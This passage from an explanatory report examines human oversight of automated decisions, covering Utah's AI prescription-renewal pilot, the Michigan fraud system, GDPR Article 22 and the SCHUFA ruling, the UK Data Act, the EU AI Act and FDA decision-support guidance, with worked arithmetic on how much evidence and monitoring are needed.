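That reason is weak, judging by the memo itself. The memo says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes blood tests for patients who take the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone or certain drugs that prevent clots. It names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which is also on the list. It also says that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly treats.

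The memo's specific proposals are more convincing. It proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. Before renewing the clot-preventing drugs, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting medicines, and send the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any of these questions. Patients on these drugs would start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor after about 90 days and then have a doctor's review twice a year. Doctors could then leave individual renewals to the AI and still check the treatment regularly.

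Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks and preventive care. Even if an automated refill is correct, the patient may miss an appointment where a doctor would have found another problem. But some people stop taking a useful drug because they can't easily renew it. The pilot would have to measure both effects to show whether patients are better off.

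### What differed between the three systems

| | Eye screening | Utah renewals | Michigan fraud findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One question about a photograph | Whether to continue one of about 190 drugs | Whether someone had deliberately cheated |
| How to check an answer | A better examination of the same eye | Medical records, tests and later health; doctors often disagree | Evidence from the claimant and employer |
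| Harm from an error | An unneeded appointment, or a delay before treatment | Often small, but sometimes serious, such as a bleed | Lost income and large penalties |
| Route to a person | A specialist sees the patients it refers | The AI, patient or pharmacist can bring in a doctor | An appeal, if the person knew about the finding |
| How to notice failure | Rejected images and specialists' findings; misses are harder to see | Doctors' checks and reported incidents | Appeals, complaints and a review that came years later |

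The argument for working alone is strongest for the eye device. It still misses about one case in eight, so its safety depends partly on a single error doing limited harm and on the test being repeated a year later. Michigan's system failed on nearly every row. People could appeal, but that gave little protection to someone who first heard of the accusation when the state took money from their wages.

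Utah's renewals are too varied for a single answer. An unnecessary month of the allergy drug cetirizine rarely hurts anyone, while a wrongly renewed anticoagulant could cause a fatal bleed. The amount of evidence should depend on the harm. Let h be the share of wrong renewals that cause serious harm, and t the highest rate of serious harm per renewal that the state will accept. The error rate p then has to satisfy p × h < t. Combining this with the rule of three gives the number of clean cases needed:

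n > 3h / t

Suppose the state will accept one serious harm per 10,000 renewals. If one wrong renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm, 30 cases without an error are enough. If one in ten does, 3,000 are needed. A fixed block of 250 cases would be more than enough for the safer drug and far too few for the riskier one. Doctors could stop checking allergy drugs long before they stopped checking anticoagulants. The MASAI trial similarly removed the second reader from most mammograms but kept two readers for the riskiest.

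Monitoring has to continue after the person leaves. In phase three, a service with 100,000 renewals a year would handle about 8,300 a month, and a 5% sample would contain about 417. At an error rate of 0.3%, doctors would find about one error a month. If the rate doubled, they would find two or three, which could easily be chance. If it jumped to 5%, they would find about 21 and should notice within the month. Checking a sample of this size would probably catch a breakdown but could easily miss a slow decline, and it can't detect errors that don't show in the file the doctors see.

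Someone also has to be able to act on a bad sample. Going back to phase one would mean checking 8,300 renewals a month, which would take about 690 hours at five minutes each. A company that had dismissed its reviewers would have to stop the service or let the errors continue. By the arithmetic in the previous section, any new reviewers might also catch too few errors to justify the ones they introduce.

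Evidence from one task doesn't automatically transfer to another. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports that in October another company, Nolla Health, announced state authorisation for an AI to issue first prescriptions, including for acne, in a three-stage pilot. An AI issuing a first prescription has to get the diagnosis and the drug right, whereas a clinician has already settled both before a renewal. Nolla therefore needs evidence from its own pilot, even if Doctronic's goes well.

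## How does the law separate support from automation?

Utah had to waive some of its prescribing rules before Doctronic's pilot could begin. Elsewhere too, the legal requirements for a system often depend on whether a person makes the decision. Under EU and UK data protection law and US device law, a person's involvement can exempt a system from requirements. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight.

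### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In effect, Article 22 bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

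The word "solely" seems to exclude decision support, and the German credit agency SCHUFA relied on a similar distinction in a dispute that reached the EU's highest court, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

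The CJEU rejected this argument. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score to the applicant, because the agency could say that it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, the German court still had to establish how much the score had mattered in OQ's case and whether an exception applied.

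After this judgment, a bank can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign each refusal. But it can be hard to tell how much a score influences the people who see it. Suppose loan officers refuse 96 of every 100 applicants with low scores. They may be following the score, or reading each file and reaching the same conclusion. The bank could find out by hiding the score in randomly chosen cases. If officers then refuse 94 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, the score makes little difference. If they refuse 60, the score accounts for 36 of the 96 refusals.

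Where a national law authorises automated decisions, the CJEU requires safeguards that include appropriate statistical methods, correction of inaccurate data and steps to minimise errors. These duties should lead to checks of each person's records, but they are less likely to reveal faulty labels. OQ could ask SCHUFA to correct a wrong entry, but no individual applicant could discover that a lender's model was trained only on data from people who got loans. The duty to minimise errors might also include retesting an old model after the economy changes, but the court didn't specify this.

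### The UK moves the person to the appeal stage

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The relevant part came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decisions, let them respond, and give them a way to reach a human and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the data protection regulator describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

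Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify which cases count, with Parliament's approval. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, advises that review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, and CMS's *UK data protection* says a statutory code of practice is also due.

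The intelligence services have a much looser test. For them, a decision is automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. At the hospital that books follow-up visits unless a nurse objects in time, a nurse too busy to read the list would probably not be meaningfully involved under the general rule. Under the intelligence services' rule, the unused chance to object would be enough to make the bookings a human decision.

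The new articles don't require anyone to test a model's labels or check whether it still works after conditions change. Complaints may reveal some faults, but mostly those that harm people who are likely to complain. Someone wrongly accused of fraud has reason to contest the decision, but a child is unlikely to appeal if a child abuse hotline wrongly dismisses a call about them.

### The AI Act asks people to be aware of automation bias

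The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The human oversight rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and stay aware of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses.

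Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to slow progress in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to check compliance.

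The rule seems to assume that people who know about automation bias can resist it. The experiments on doctors give reason to doubt this, since even physicians trained in AI followed wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found nothing in the law's drafting history to explain why it names only this cognitive bias. They also argue that the Act puts too much responsibility on providers. For example, a nurse may need more time to read a provider's on-screen warning, and only the hospital can give her that time. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and the organisations using their systems accountable.

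Article 14 does at least assign someone to look for distribution shift, since a model may perform unexpectedly on unfamiliar cases. But it only requires that these people be able to notice problems, and doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. In the heart-sound experiment, most participants didn't notice that the AI was failing.

The Act separately addresses some faulty labels by requiring providers of high-risk systems to look for biases that could harm health or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The July regulation also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose when strictly necessary. Researchers needed such data to find that health spending understated Black patients' needs. Checks for bias could still miss a proxy label that is equally misleading for every group.

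### Advice a clinician can check

In the US, software for diagnosing or treating patients can count as a medical device, which may need the FDA's permission before sale. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four tests that software must pass to qualify:

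- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth test rests on the strongest assumptions about the person using the software. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language which inputs the software needs, how they built and validated it, and what data they used. Clinicians should be able to judge whether those data represent their own patients. The software should also flag missing or corrupted inputs in each case.

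Naming a large training dataset isn't enough to pass the fourth test. The FDA gives the example of a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails partly because clinicians can't see how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density, or whether the validation data were independent. They also can't see which facts most influenced a recommendation.

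This kind of disclosure could have shown a nurse how heavily the Taiwanese readmission score relied on a code for planned stays. But it wouldn't have revealed that two weeks were missing from the original labels, because the developers didn't know.

Strictly speaking, software that gives one specific answer instead of options fails the third test. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. Its examples show how a small change can bring a similar tool back under regulation:

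| FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Predicts such a problem within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time readings, to guide immediate care |

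Urgency matters because a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis of the advice, and the FDA holds that automation bias increases under time pressure. A sepsis alert is therefore a device, even if a doctor decides what to do about it. Stricter rules seem sensible here, given how differently Epic's first sepsis model performed outside its developer's tests. But the FDA still doesn't define "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out.

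The fourth test requires developers to disclose much of what a clinician would need to spot a difference between the training data and their own patients. It doesn't establish that clinicians read or understand this information. In its examples of software that passes, the FDA expects users to have enough time and training to assess the underlying studies, but Jamieson and Goldfarb described doctors who are constantly interrupted and have a weak grasp of basic statistics. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the advice, but it doesn't require this for every product.

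### Does requiring a person protect anyone?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". They assume, without good evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency can then adopt a faulty tool and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the official who approves each decision.

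In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to how companies and researchers describe their systems. By analogy with greenwashing, they use "humanwashing" for talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system sound safe without showing that the human has any effect. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to remotely controlled machines, in which sensors send information to an operator, who sends commands back. Most decision systems have no such loop. For example, a loan officer may approve hundreds of applications without learning how any of them turned out.

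They also point to a legal incentive to involve a person. If safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions, adding a person can remove those safeguards, even if that person changes nothing. Wilson and colleagues expect that most AI systems will fall outside the GDPR's protections for this reason. That may be too pessimistic after the SCHUFA judgment, in which the court considered how much a score influences decisions in practice. Still, someone affected by a decision may have trouble proving that influence, because the bank holds the records.

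Human involvement has a purpose besides catching errors. People affected by a decision need someone who can hear their side, explain the reasons and change the result. The GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision serve this purpose, and they can matter even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the model. An affected person may know that a record is wrong, or have had a good reason for missing a hearing, and an automated system may give them no way to say so.

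This reply supports a right of appeal more strongly than a rule that someone must approve every case. In the earlier example, the reviewer checked all 10,000 cases, caught 30% of errors and wrongly overturned 3% of correct answers, raising the total from 500 errors to 635. If the system instead decided alone and 160 people contested the result, 40 of them with good reason, a reviewer with the same error rates would correct 12 errors and wrongly reverse about four correct decisions. The total would fall from 500 to about 492, because a quarter of the contested decisions were wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions.

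But the other 460 errors never reach the reviewer. An appeal also comes too late for some harms, such as a missed cancer. People can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and many of those accused in Michigan didn't know. Even a named official can do little without the relevant information. OQ's bank had made the final decision, but on the court's reasoning it probably couldn't have explained her score.

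Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the debate focuses too narrowly on one person and one machine, when good oversight also depends on professionals' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people they make decisions about. For example, a doctor who gets a confident answer from an AI may stop asking a colleague for a second opinion, and so miss a disagreement that would have revealed an error. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the Allegheny County hotline, where workers had spoken to the callers.

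### Requiring evidence that oversight works

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the tool. Wilson and colleagues likewise want anyone who claims to have a human in the loop to show what effect that person has. They propose surveying staff about how often they override AI systems, and watching them at work to see what they can find out and when they can intervene.

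Existing law leaves room for such requirements. UK ministers could decide that review doesn't count as meaningful unless an organisation has tested it. The European standards could require providers and users to measure how many errors overseers catch, and the FDA could recommend user testing more widely.

If the law judged human involvement by how often staff override a model, an organisation could meet the test by telling staff to override a fixed share of cases. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of cases and staff override 500 of 10,000 at random. About five of those overrides would correct an error and 495 would create one, but the records would show a human actively involved. Regulators would therefore also need to know how many overrides were right and how many of the model's errors staff missed.
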